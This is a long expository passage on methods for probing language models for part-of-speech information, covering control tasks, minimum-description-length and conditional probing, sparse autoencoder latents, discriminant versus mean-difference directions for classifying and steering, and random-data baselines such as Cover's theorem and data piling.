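A perfect probe would predict part-of-speech tags equally well from a trained or an untrained network, as long as different sentences produced different activations. Its accuracy would therefore measure how far a sentence determines its tags, which is a fact about the language rather than the model.

Pimentel and colleagues also criticise the control task because it gives each word one label, which removes all ambiguity and makes a lookup table the best possible solution. They see no reason to prefer probes that are bad at memorising when people learn much of their language by memorising words. They propose comparing activations with simpler vectors computed from those activations, such as a fixed vector for each word. Belinkov reports that later work found the two kinds of control almost equivalent, both in theory and in experiments.

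In their own experiments, they used deep nonlinear probes to compare a multilingual version of BERT with fastText word vectors in eleven languages. In English, the uncertainty about the part-of-speech tag was initially 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.39 bits given the fastText vector and 0.23 bits given BERT's activation, so BERT's advantage was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and in Turkish it left 0.13 bits more uncertainty. For the labels of dependency links, BERT did better in every language, and its largest advantage was 12.2%, in English.

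The negative results show that even the best of 50 trained probes failed to extract all the information in the activations. They cannot be true differences in information, because an activation from which the word can be recovered contains at least as much information as a fixed vector for that word. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that researchers should define and measure how easily information can be extracted.

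The theorem settles whether the information is present, but makes that question uninteresting. It doesn't affect the claim that part of speech is linearly decodable, because that claim is about what one restricted kind of probe can do. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with an encrypted document, which contains the same information about its topic as the original but is useless to a reader without the key. A model can be useful by making information easier to extract, even though it can't create any.

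### Measuring the effort a probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily tags can be extracted from a model's activations. In their setup, two people have the activations for a text, but only one has the tags and wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. The message can be shorter when the tags are easier to predict from the activations.

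In one version of the method, the sender starts by transmitting the tags for 0.1% of the text without any compression. With 45 possible tags, each costs log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits. Both people then train the same probe on these tags. For the next block of text, the sender transmits only what the probe doesn't predict. A tag to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits if p is 0.9 and 6.6 bits if p is 0.01. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and continue, with blocks that grow until the whole text is done. The total is

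L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(tag | activation)

where t₁ is the number of tags in the first block and K the number of possible tags. The sum runs over all later words, each predicted by the latest probe. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well has a high total, even if its final accuracy is excellent.

Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's control task, using ELMo and a probe with two hidden layers.

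| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First context layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Second context layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

Accuracy is misleading for the fixed word vectors. The probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, because a fixed vector identifies the word and a word's random tag never changes with context. But the probe needed far more data to learn the random tags, and their message was nearly twice as long as the one for the real tags. At the first context layer, it was more than five times as long.

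A second version of the method also counts the bits needed to transmit the probe itself, and removes units that take more bits to transmit than they save. At the first context layer, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260. The two versions give consistent results, with real tags learnable from fewer examples and with a smaller probe than random tags. *Pareto Probing* (2020) similarly proposes reporting accuracy and complexity together, because it is easy to achieve a good value of either one alone.

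In a separate experiment, Voita and Titov also compared trained and untrained networks, keeping ELMo's trained word vectors in the untrained one. Accuracy was 97.8% with the trained first context layer and 95.7% with random weights. The messages were 192 kilobits long with the trained layer, 294 with random weights and 462 with the word vectors alone. Training clearly makes the tags easier to extract, but the untrained layer's random mixing of neighbouring words was enough to produce about 60% of the reduction from 462 to 192 kilobits.

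These results answer the objection that probing cannot reveal anything about a model, because two sets of activations with the same information can have very different description lengths. They are less direct evidence of linear structure, because the probes were nonlinear. A short description length shows that the tags follow some simple pattern in the activations, but that pattern need not be a weighted sum.

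### Conditional probing

Description length still includes what the word alone reveals, which Hewitt and colleagues remove. The usual comparison instead trains one probe on the activation and another on a fixed word vector, then subtracts the second score from the first. But suppose that a model's upper layers recorded part of speech only for ambiguous words like "walk", and nothing for words like "the". A probe on those layers would do worse than a probe on fixed word vectors, because ambiguous words are relatively rare. The comparison would suggest that the layers held less grammatical information than the word vectors, even though they held the part of speech of ambiguous words in context, which fixed word vectors lack.

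Conditional probing gives the word vector to both probes:

conditional score = Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

This control compares the probe's performance when it receives the fixed word vector B and the activation h with its performance when a vector of zeros, 0, replaces h. Performance, written Perf, is measured by how much probability the probe gives to the correct tags. The difference between the two scores measures only what the activation adds to the word vector.

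Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes throughout, so their scores measure what is linearly decodable. For the 17 Universal Dependencies tags, the usual comparison gave ELMo's first context layer an advantage of 0.20 bits over the word vectors and the second layer 0.16. The conditional scores were 0.22 for the first layer and 0.20 for the second, so taking the word into account halved the apparent decline between layers, from 0.04 bits to 0.02. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, the usual comparison also shows part-of-speech information declining in the later layers, but conditional probing shows that the information missing from the word vectors persists much deeper.

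This is good evidence that models compute something about part of speech from context and keep it in linearly decodable form. But at ELMo's first context layer, context added only about 0.2 bits for part of speech, compared with 1.00 bits for dependency labels. The word alone is usually enough to identify its part of speech, as Pimentel and colleagues had concluded. The method also doesn't remove the influence of neighbouring words. If an activation preserved the information that the previous word was "the", a linear probe could use this to recognise a noun, even if the model had not assigned the word to any grammatical class.

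Stricter tests either hold the word constant, by requiring a probe to distinguish the noun "walk" from the verb "walk", or use nonsense words, which have no usual tag to memorise.

### LLaMA-3-8B and its sparse latents

*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, September 2026) applied several of these controls to a larger model, LLaMA-3-8B. It also investigated how the information is distributed, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a few active units, called latents, out of a possible 131,072 in this case. Researchers hope that single latents will correspond to concepts people can understand, which raises the question of whether there is one for nouns and another for verbs.

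The text came from GUM, an English collection of 14,353 sentences from many genres with Universal Dependencies tags. Bondielli and colleagues took the activations for the first token of each word from layer 30, near the top of the model. For each tag, they trained a linear classifier to separate words with that tag from all others, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero. They compared the results with those from the unprocessed activations, from the model's fixed token embeddings and from random tags for each word.

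| Input and labels | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 30 activations, real tags | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Fixed token embeddings, real tags | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Sparse latents from layer 30, real tags | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Random tag for each word | 0.54 | 0.42 |

The F1 score for a tag combines the share of words with that tag that the classifier finds and the share of the classifier's predictions of that tag that are right. Macro-F1 averages these scores with equal weight for every tag, so rare tags such as interjections count as much as nouns.

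To see how many latents are needed, Bondielli and colleagues ranked them by their weight in each tag's classifier. From the top of each list, they took just enough latents that 95% of the words with that tag activated at least one. This gave 498 latents across all 17 tags. A classifier that used only these reached a cross-validated accuracy of 0.87, almost the same as with the full set. Replacing half of the 498 with random latents lowered accuracy to 0.69, and replacing all of them lowered it to 0.24. The selected latents therefore carry most of the decodable information.

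Many of the 498 latents were active on words of other classes, and 12% belonged to the groups for two or more tags. To measure this overlap on new text, Bondielli and colleagues took the words with a given tag and divided the rate at which that tag's own group was active by the sum of the rates for all 17 groups. The average was 0.27, where 1 would mean that only the right group responded and about 0.06 would mean that all groups responded equally. In short constructed sentences such as "I see the dog", the right group was active for 94% of the words, but only 19% of the tags suggested by active groups were correct. Some of the wrong tags came from latents that respond to the first token of a sentence, whatever its class.

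Determiners, conjunctions and other classes with few members tended to need fewer latents than nouns or adjectives. A few latents that each respond to a single word can cover such a class, without any latent for the class as a whole. Bondielli and colleagues therefore advise against reading the lower count as a sign that the model represents these classes more abstractly.

### Does lexical identity play a minor role?

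The probe was 34 points more accurate on real tags than on random ones. Bondielli and colleagues conclude that part of speech cannot be reduced to memorised words and that lexical identity "plays a minor role". The first half of this conclusion is justified, because if the probe had only memorised a separate label for each word, random tags should have been about as easy to learn as real ones.

The second half conflicts with their own result for token embeddings. An embedding, the model's fixed starting vector for a token, contains information only about that token, yet embeddings alone gave an accuracy of 0.88. Thirty layers of processing raised this to 0.92, which removes a third of the errors, and the sparse latents did no better than the embeddings. On these figures, token identity plays the major role.

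The two results are compatible because the random-tag control tests whether a probe can learn an arbitrary label for each word, while the embedding control tests how much a word reveals about its real tag, including anything that words of the same class have in common. LLaMA's embeddings of different nouns probably resemble one another, which would make real tags much easier to learn than random ones. But these embeddings are fixed for each word, so their resemblance is knowledge about vocabulary and doesn't require the model to analyse a sentence.

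The experiment may underestimate what context contributes. LLaMA processes text from left to right, so its activation at the first token of a word cannot depend on the rest of the word or the words after it. The average also hides the cases where context matters most. Equal scores for the latents and the embeddings do not mean that both get the same words right. For example, the latents might do better on ambiguous words and worse on rare ones. Conditional probing could settle this by giving a classifier the embedding together with the layer-30 activation or the latents.

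Bondielli and colleagues repeated part of the analysis at other depths. The selected latents gave accuracies of 0.87 at layer 2, 0.88 at layer 15 and 0.87 at layer 30, while macro-F1 rose from 0.77 to 0.81. They interpret this as evidence that part of speech is organised similarly throughout the model. One would also expect similar scores across layers if most of the score came from token identity, which is available from the start.

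### Properties that a model's task does not require

Even a probe that passes all these controls does not show that the model uses what the probe finds. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this by training models on data in which a particular property could not help with the task. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They took a standard dataset and kept only the sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a model choose an answer. They made similar datasets in which every subject, or every object, was singular.

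They then probed the models on other sentences, where the property did vary. The probe decoded tense with 82.8% accuracy from one recurrent model that averages its vectors over the sentence, and with 82.9% accuracy from the same kind of model trained on equally many ordinary pairs. For subject number (singular or plural), the figures were 78.8% and 79.5%. Guessing would give 50%. The probe's training and test data contained different target words, so memorising words cannot explain the result.

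Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started the recurrent model with random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which was still above chance. In another experiment, with artificial data, models encoded properties that varied at random and were irrelevant to the task.

These experiments used nonlinear probes and concerned tense and number instead of part of speech. Their task also differed from language modelling, because tense could not help the models perform it, whereas part of speech very probably helps a language model predict the next word. The experiments therefore don't show that language models ignore part of speech, but they do rule out the general argument that a network must use a property because a probe can decode it.

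*Every Part Has Its Role* (Iyer and Shani, October 2026) reports a similar mismatch in a current language model, Llama-3-8B. Iyer and Shani trained the model further on text in which they had replaced some words with synonyms or more general terms, so "The tired coach ran home" might become "The tired trainer ran home". They replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives or all three, and compared each resulting model with one trained on repetitions of the original sentences.

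Replacing all three classes changed the model's activations most. Iyer and Shani measured this with centred kernel alignment, a score that is 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry. At the last layer, similarity to the original model was 0.743 after replacing all three classes and 0.810 after replacing only verbs. Replacing all three with dictionary alternatives also improved a linear probe for nouns, verbs and adjectives most, by 0.45 percentage points over the comparison model at the last layer. The comparison models gained about 1.5 points over the original Llama, so most of the improvement in these probes did not come from the replacements.

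Iyer and Shani also tested the models on seven classification tasks, including spam and logical fallacy detection. Replacing verbs gave the highest average accuracy in six of the eight combinations of training text and replacement type, even though the verb models had hardly improved in the probe. Across all eight combinations, replacing verbs raised accuracy by about 1.2 points on average, while replacing all three classes made almost no difference (−0.15 points).

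This is weaker evidence about whether models use the information they encode than the experiments by Ravichander and colleagues. A difference of 0.45 points is small, and the classification tasks may not require Llama to distinguish nouns from verbs any better than it already could. Further training also changes many things in a model at once, so we can't attribute a change in performance to how the model encodes part of speech.

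## How linear discriminant analysis chooses a direction, and what that direction means

A linear probe gives researchers a direction in activation space as well as an accuracy. They often plot activations along this direction or edit an activation by changing its component along it. For linear discriminant analysis, a short formula gives the direction exactly. The formula shows why the direction that best separates nouns from verbs usually differs from the mean difference, the vector from the average verb to the average noun.

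### Separating two classes

The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced the method in 1936. Suppose a researcher wants to separate nouns from verbs with a weight vector w, which gives each activation h the score w·h. Fisher's criterion compares the gap between the average scores of the two classes with the spread of scores inside each class:

J(w) = (w·d)² / (wᵀSw)

Here d is the difference between the two class means, and S is the within-class covariance matrix, which describes how the entries of an activation vary together among words of the same class. The numerator is the squared difference between the two classes' average scores, and the denominator is the variance of the scores within a class.

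Doubling w doubles both the gap and the spread, so it leaves J unchanged. The researcher can therefore fix the gap at w·d = 1 and look for the w with the smallest within-class variance. At that minimum, Sw has to be a multiple of d, which gives

w ∝ S⁻¹d

The linear discriminant direction equals the difference between the class means only in special cases, such as when the activations vary equally and independently in every direction.

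A small example shows what the inverse covariance does. Suppose activations have two entries, x and y, and the average verb is at (0, 0) while the average noun is at (1, 0). The mean difference is then (1, 0), so the classes differ on average only in x. Within each class, x and y both have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. This could happen if something unrelated to part of speech, such as the word's position in the sentence, added the same amount to both entries.

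To keep the gap at 1, the weight on x has to be 1. If the weight on y is v, the within-class variance of the score is 1 + 1.8v + v², which is smallest when v = −0.9. The discriminant direction is therefore proportional to (1, −0.9), and the variance falls from 1 to 0.19.

The weight on y is nearly as large as the weight on x, although y alone cannot tell nouns from verbs. Combined with x, y helps because it measures the interference from position. For example, a verb late in its sentence might be at (1.2, 1.2). A classifier that uses only x, with a cut-off of 0.5 halfway between the class averages, would label it a noun. The discriminant score is 1.2 − 0.9 × 1.2 = 0.12, which is below 0.5, so the discriminant correctly labels it a verb.

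If nouns and verbs are equally common and normally distributed, the accuracy along any direction is Φ(√J / 2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Accuracy is about 69% along the mean difference, where J is 1, and about 87% along the discriminant direction, where J is 1/0.19, or about 5.3.

### Seventeen tags and sixteen dimensions

With more than two classes, a matrix B that describes the spread of the class averages replaces the single mean difference:

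B = Σ p_c (m_c − m)(m_c − m)ᵀ

The sum runs over the classes, where p_c is the share of words in class c, m_c is the average activation of those words, and m is the average activation of all words. The method then finds directions w with a large ratio wᵀBw / wᵀSw. These directions are solutions of Bw = λSw, and the λ for each direction is its ratio.

The vectors m_c − m, weighted by their classes' shares, add up to zero, so each can be calculated from the others. For C classes, these vectors therefore span at most C − 1 dimensions, and B contributes nothing outside them. Universal Dependencies has 17 tags, so there are at most 16 useful directions. A two-dimensional plot shows only two of these, so tags that overlap in the plot may be well separated along one of the others.

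Linear discriminant analysis needs only two directions to separate three classes. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (2022) finds the two axes that separate nouns, verbs and adjectives in layer 8 of XLM-R, a transformer trained on many languages, and then projects activations from every layer onto them. Keeping the axes fixed shows whether the same directions separate the classes at other depths. Fitting new axes at each layer would show only whether some directions separate them there.

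A discriminant plot can make part of speech look more prominent in the activations than it is. In the two-entry example, the discriminant direction separates the classes with 87% accuracy but accounts for only 11% of the total variance of the activations. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variance without using the labels, would give a direction close to (1, 1). That direction accounts for 90% of the variance, but it mostly reflects position, and classifying along it is only 61% accurate.

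### The assumption of equal covariance

Fisher's ratio can be calculated for data of any shape. The further result that no classifier of any kind can beat the discriminant depends on two assumptions, that each class has a normal distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. The logarithm of the odds that a word is a noun is then

log odds = dᵀS⁻¹h + constant

In general, this expression also contains squares and products of the entries of h. They cancel when the two classes have the same covariance, leaving a sum of the entries weighted by the discriminant's weights. If the covariances differ, the best boundary is usually curved.

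Parts of speech probably violate the assumption that all classes have equal covariance. English has a handful of common determiners and many thousands of nouns, so determiner activations may form a few tight groups while noun activations spread widely. Linear discriminant analysis uses one pooled covariance for all classes, which may fit neither determiners nor nouns well. The discriminant can still separate the two, but it isn't guaranteed to be the best classifier.

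Estimating the covariance is also hard in a large model. For activations of width 4,096, S has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse if the researcher has fewer words than dimensions. A common remedy is to add a constant λ to the diagonal:

w ∝ (S + λI)⁻¹d

As λ grows, S matters less and the direction turns towards the mean difference. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses λ in this way to define a family of directions that runs from the discriminant to the mean difference. It then tests each direction both for classifying activations and for steering the model. In the two-entry example, the family looks like this:

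| λ | Direction | Accuracy | Squared cosine with the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (discriminant) | (1, −0.90) | 87% | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | (1, −0.75) | 86% | 0.64 |
| 1 | (1, −0.45) | 79% | 0.83 |
| Very large (mean difference) | (1, 0) | 69% | 1.00 |

The ridge regression probes that Li and Subramani used for inflection are closely related. With two classes and centred data, ridge regression gives a direction from this family, and the size of its penalty determines λ. Probing the same activations with different penalties can therefore give noticeably different directions.

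### Deleting or swapping along the direction

To delete a direction from an activation, a researcher can subtract the activation's component along it. If u is the direction scaled to length 1, this orthogonal projection is

new h = h − (h·u)u

Deleting the discriminant direction in the example removes the score that separated the classes with 87% accuracy. But the class averages still differ by about (0.45, 0.50), and a new classifier can use that difference to reach 60% accuracy. Deleting the mean difference instead leaves only y, which has the same distribution for nouns and verbs, so accuracy falls to 50%, no better than guessing. In general, no linear classifier can beat a constant guess once the class averages are equal. If a probe still works after a researcher has deleted the best discriminant direction, the deletion may have missed part of the mean difference, so the result doesn't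 show that the model stored the property twice.

In a swap, the researcher replaces an activation's component along u with the component from another input. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, a benchmark for methods that find directions in language models, use the formula

new h = h_base + ((h_source − h_base)·u)u

If the base inputs are verbs and the source inputs are nouns, the average edit is (d·u)u. When u is the mean difference, the average edit is (1, 0), which turns the average verb into the average noun. When u is the discriminant direction, the average edit is (0.55, −0.50). This moves x only 55% of the way to the noun mean and also shifts y, where the class means don't differ.

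The general rule follows from the angle θ between u and the mean difference. The average edit has length |d| cos θ, because that is the length of the mean difference's projection onto u. The edit itself lies at angle θ to the mean difference, so its component along the mean difference is shorter by another factor of cos θ:

share of the mean difference transferred = cos² θ

In the example, the angle is 42 degrees, so the share, which is the squared cosine, is 55%. It would be 25% at 60 degrees and 3% at 80 degrees.

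The squared cosine measures how the activation changes, which may differ from how much the model's output changes. A later layer that reads only x receives 55% of the usual difference between a verb and a noun, while one that reads x − 0.9y receives the full difference, because 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 1. A weak effect from swapping along the discriminant direction would therefore suggest that the later layers read part of speech along some other direction, but would not show that they don't use it.

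Swapping along the mean difference has its own problem when the two inputs differ in other ways. For example, a verb early in its sentence might be at (−1, −1), and a noun late in another sentence at (2, 1). A noun in the verb's position would be at about (0, −1). Swapping x gives (2, −1), because the noun's late position also affects its x entry. Swapping along the discriminant direction gives (−0.34, −1.60), which is closer to the target. Arora and colleagues largely avoid the problem by using pairs of inputs that differ in a single feature, such as "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators". If the noun in the example had been at (0, −1), swapping x would have given exactly the right answer.

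### Weights that read a signal and patterns that show where it is

Neuroscientists had misread the weights of linear classifiers for years before researchers applied such classifiers to language models. They trained a classifier on recordings from many sensors and assumed that the sensors with large weights picked up the brain process under study. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that this inference is wrong. In one example, one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second reading from the first, so both sensors get weights of equal size, even though the second picks up no brain signal. In another example, the sensor without the signal gets twice the weight of the sensor with it.

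Haufe and colleagues distinguish between a filter and a pattern. A filter is a set of weights for extracting a signal from the data. A pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each entry of the data. The pattern belongs to a model of how the data arise,

h = a·s + noise

where s is the signal and a is its pattern. The filter w belongs to a model that runs in the opposite direction and estimates the signal from the data as w·h. In the terms used for language models, good filters show that a property is linearly decodable, while the claim that it is linearly encoded is about patterns.

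For a single linear classifier, a simple formula converts the filter into the corresponding pattern:

a ∝ Cov(h) w

Cov(h) is the covariance of all the activations, including the differences between classes. In the two-entry example with equally common classes, x has a total variance of 1.25, y has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.9. Multiplying this covariance matrix by (1, −0.9) gives (0.44, 0), which points along the mean difference. Haufe and colleagues prove that the pattern is always proportional to d in two-class discriminant analysis, because multiplying by Cov(h) cancels the correction by the inverse covariance.

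They also tested the distinction on simulated recordings from 64 sensors, in which 10% of the data was the signal, 60% was a distracting signal and 30% was noise. They fitted logistic regression, another kind of linear classifier, to 100 such datasets. The correlation between its weights and the true pattern was between 0.44 and 0.76, depending on the type of penalty. Converting the weights raised the correlation to between 0.96 and 0.99. All the classifiers put large weights on a corner of the sensor grid that contained only the distracting signal, and these weights were so consistent across datasets that they would have passed a significance test.

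Penalties that push most weights to zero don't solve the problem. A classifier can extract a signal present in many sensors with only a few nonzero weights, and may need many to extract a signal present in just one. In their study of LLaMA-3-8B, Bondielli and colleagues ranked sparse latents by their weight in each tag's classifier. But a latent can get a large weight because it helps cancel interference, so its weight alone doesn't show that it responds to words with that tag.

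Haufe and colleagues warn that the pattern this conversion produces can be no better than the signal the classifier extracts, and that it can't separate processes that occur together. For instance, nouns follow "the" more often than verbs do, so the difference between the mean noun and verb activations will also include any information the activations carry about the previous word.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared the mean difference with a classifier's weights in image networks, where they could measure the true direction. They inserted artificial features into images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and recorded how each image's activation changed. In every convolutional layer of one network, on all three datasets with controlled features, the mean difference was closer to the true change than the classifier's weights were,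 although the weights separated the images better.

No experiment of this kind could isolate part of speech in a model that processes text from left to right. Such a model always computes the same activation for "walk" after the same preceding words. To make "walk" a noun instead of a verb, a researcher has to change those words, so any difference in the activation will also reflect the change in context.

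### How far apart the two vectors are in language models

Most probing studies use logistic regression instead of discriminant analysis. Logistic regression chooses the weights that make the true labels as probable as possible, without modelling how the activations vary. Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove in *The Geometry of Truth* that it finds the same direction as discriminant analysis when given unlimited data from two normal distributions with the same covariance. With limited data, the two directions can differ. If a straight boundary separates the training examples perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty converges on the boundary with the widest margin, which depends on the examples nearest to it. A strong penalty pulls the direction towards the difference between the class means.

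Several studies of language models have measured the angle between a probe's weights and the mean difference. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) compares the two for positive and negative adjectives in template-generated film reviews. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares them for compassion and honesty. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compares the weights of its 150 probes for helpful reasoning states with the pattern from Haufe and colleagues' formula. That pattern is almost identical to the mean difference, with a median cosine of 0.99.

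| Property and model | Cosine | Squared cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, GPT-2 small | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Compassion, Llama | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Honesty, Llama | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Honesty, Qwen | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Helpful reasoning state, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Helpful reasoning state, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.23 | 0.05 |

The choice of vector hardly matters for sentiment, but for the reasoning states, a swap along the probe's weights would transfer less than a tenth of the mean difference. The weights were also less stable than the mean difference. When the researchers trained each probe five times on different parts of the data, the least similar pair of weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the mean difference.

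*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* attributes the lower figure for honesty in Qwen to greater overlap between the classes, which increases the benefit of using a classifier direction other than the mean difference. The sentiment result fits this explanation, since the template kept almost everything except sentiment constant. None of these studies measured part of speech. In ordinary text, nouns differ from one another in meaning, number, frequency and position, so a classifier has plenty of variation to cancel. The weights of a noun–verb probe would therefore probably differ substantially in direction from the mean difference, but this needs to be measured in each model.

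### Different vectors for classifying and intervening

Marks and Tegmark studied whether LLaMA-2 models represent the truth of simple statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine". They used the discriminant, S⁻¹d, to classify new statements of the same kind as the training data. For other kinds of statements they used the mean difference, d, since the covariance of one dataset may not fit another. They also added d to activations, or subtracted it, to change the model's behaviour.

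The discriminant can be described as the difference between the class means after whitening, which rescales the space so that activations vary equally and independently in every direction. In the whitened space, the direction that best separates the classes is also the direction between their means. The two differ after conversion back to the original space because, as Yao and colleagues showed, weights applied to activations and a vector added to them convert differently.

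To compare interventions, Marks and Tegmark found directions from statements about cities and used them to edit the model's activations for statements about Spanish vocabulary. They scaled each direction so that adding it would make its own probe score the average false statement the same as the average true one. For logistic regression, this scaled edit equals (d·u)u, so the squared-cosine rule applies. They scored the effect as 0 if the edit changed nothing and 1 if the model became as confident about false statements as it was about true ones.

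| Model and edit | Logistic regression | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B, false to true | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, true to false | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, false to true | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, true to false | 0.99 | 0.89 |

In the smaller model, the mean difference was far more effective for edits than logistic regression, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the larger model, their effectiveness differed little, and logistic regression did better in one case. The results support using the mean difference for edits, but the size of its advantage depends on the model.

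A direction can also have a large effect on a model's output without representing what the researcher thinks it does. Marks and Tegmark calculated another mean difference from text that was unrelated to truth and ended in either likely or unlikely words. Probes trained on this text were poor at identifying true statements overall. Yet adding the mean difference to the 13B model's activations scored 0.70 for making the model treat false statements as true, almost as high as the direction from the city statements. True statements in the Spanish test data were also much more probable as text, so the edit may have worked through probability. Adding a mean difference between nouns and verbs could likewise change a model's predictions through properties that correlate with part of speech.

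### The case for the discriminant

The discriminant is the right tool for finding out whether part of speech is linearly decodable. In the two-entry example, the mean difference has an error rate of 31%, compared with 13% for the discriminant, so a researcher using the mean difference might wrongly conclude that the activations contained little information about the tag. Subtracting y recovers that information by removing interference. When the classes are normal and share a covariance, no other method can do better. Marks and Tegmark accept this, since they use the discriminant whenever the test data resemble the training data.

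There is also reason to expect that later layers detect nouns using something like the discriminant direction. A neuron in a later layer takes a weighted sum of the activation, so its weights are a filter. If the neuron's role is to respond to nouns, training should favour weights that cancel the interference from position, for the same reason that fitting a classifier does. On this view, the discriminant is the better guide to how later layers detect a noun, while the mean difference more closely reflects what earlier layers add for it.

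This argument is plausible but far from conclusive. A later layer doesn't have to classify words by part of speech at all, and its weights may have to serve several purposes, so training may produce a direction that is poor for this classification. The covariance a researcher estimates also depends on the chosen text and classes, while the model learned from all its training data. The prediction can be tested by swapping values along the direction that a layer uses, which should fully change the layer's response even if the swap transfers little of the mean difference. The evidence so far is unfavourable. Arora and colleagues found that swaps along discriminant directions had barely more effect than swaps along random ones.

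## Tests on random data: separation and regular geometry that discriminant methods produce by themselves

Linear discriminant analysis uses the labels to choose its axes, so a plot of nouns and verbs along those axes shows the greatest separation the method could find. In a space with thousands of dimensions, it can also separate groups drawn at random. A researcher therefore needs to know how much separation the method produces by itself before treating separate clusters as a fact about a language model.

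### How many labellings a plane can separate

There are 16 ways to sort the four corners of a square into two labelled classes, counting the two that leave a class empty. A straight line can separate the classes in 14 of them. The other two put diagonally opposite corners in the same class, as in the earlier example where two entries have the same sign for nouns and opposite signs for verbs.

Thomas Cover published a formula for the general case in 1965. If a plane has N adjustable weights, the number of labellings of n points that it can separate is

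C(n, N) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose N−1)]

A plane needs one weight for each dimension and one more for its offset, so that it need not pass through the origin. N is therefore 3 for the square, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. The points have to be in general position. In a two-dimensional space, for example, no three points can lie on one line. Repeated words break this condition at layer 0, where every token of a word has the same vector.

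Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. Suppose that a plane separates the existing points and can pass exactly through the new one. A tiny shift then puts the new point on either side, so one separable labelling becomes two. If no separating plane can pass through the new point, the labelling leads to only one. Making a plane pass through a given point uses up one of its weights, so

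C(n+1, N) = C(n, N) + C(n, N−1)

At a width of 4,096, a plane with an offset can separate any labelling of 4,097 points in general position, and exactly half of all labellings of 8,194 points. The proportion it can separate falls abruptly around 8,194 points, from all but about one labelling in 2,000 at 7,900 points to only about one in 2,000 at 8,500.

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, also asked whether separating the training points determines the class of a new point. Cover calls the new point ambiguous if some planes that separate the training points put it in one class and some put it in the other. At width 4,096, every new point in general position is ambiguous when there are 4,096 or fewer training points, whatever their labels. With 8,194 training points and random labels that a plane can separate, a new point is still ambiguous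 about 98% of the time. A probe trained on so few tokens may classify new ones well, but separating its training tokens is no evidence that it will.

The largest probing studies are well outside this range. Shi and colleagues, for example, trained their part-of-speech probes on 87,366 words, and a plane in 4,096 dimensions could separate only a negligible share of the possible labellings of that many points. If a plot shows only a few thousand tokens, a plane in the same number of dimensions could separate most of their possible labellings.

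### Data piling

With few enough tokens, a discriminant can both separate the classes and give all the training tokens of a class exactly the same value, which is called data piling. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) describes a result by the statisticians Ahn and Marron, who showed that directions with this property exist when the number of dimensions is at least the number of training points minus one.

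In the four-word model from the introduction, for example, the direction (1, 1, 0, 0) gives both nouns the value 1 and both verbs the value 0.

Fisher's criterion is infinite along such a direction because the spread within each class is zero. Of these directions, Ahn and Marron's maximal data piling direction has the widest gap between the classes. In a plot, each class would appear as a single point, far from the other.

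Random data produces the same separation. Suppose a researcher takes 100 noise vectors of width 4,096, with variance 1 in every entry, and labels half of them nouns and half verbs. Along the maximal data piling direction, the two piles lie about 13 units apart. New noise vectors with either label land around the midpoint, with a standard deviation of 1, so the gap in the training data does not carry over to them.

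Piling can also reflect a real difference. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) discusses directions along which independent test data also form two piles as the number of dimensions grows and the sample size stays fixed. Researchers can therefore use new data, but not the training data alone, to tell a real difference from an accident of fitting.

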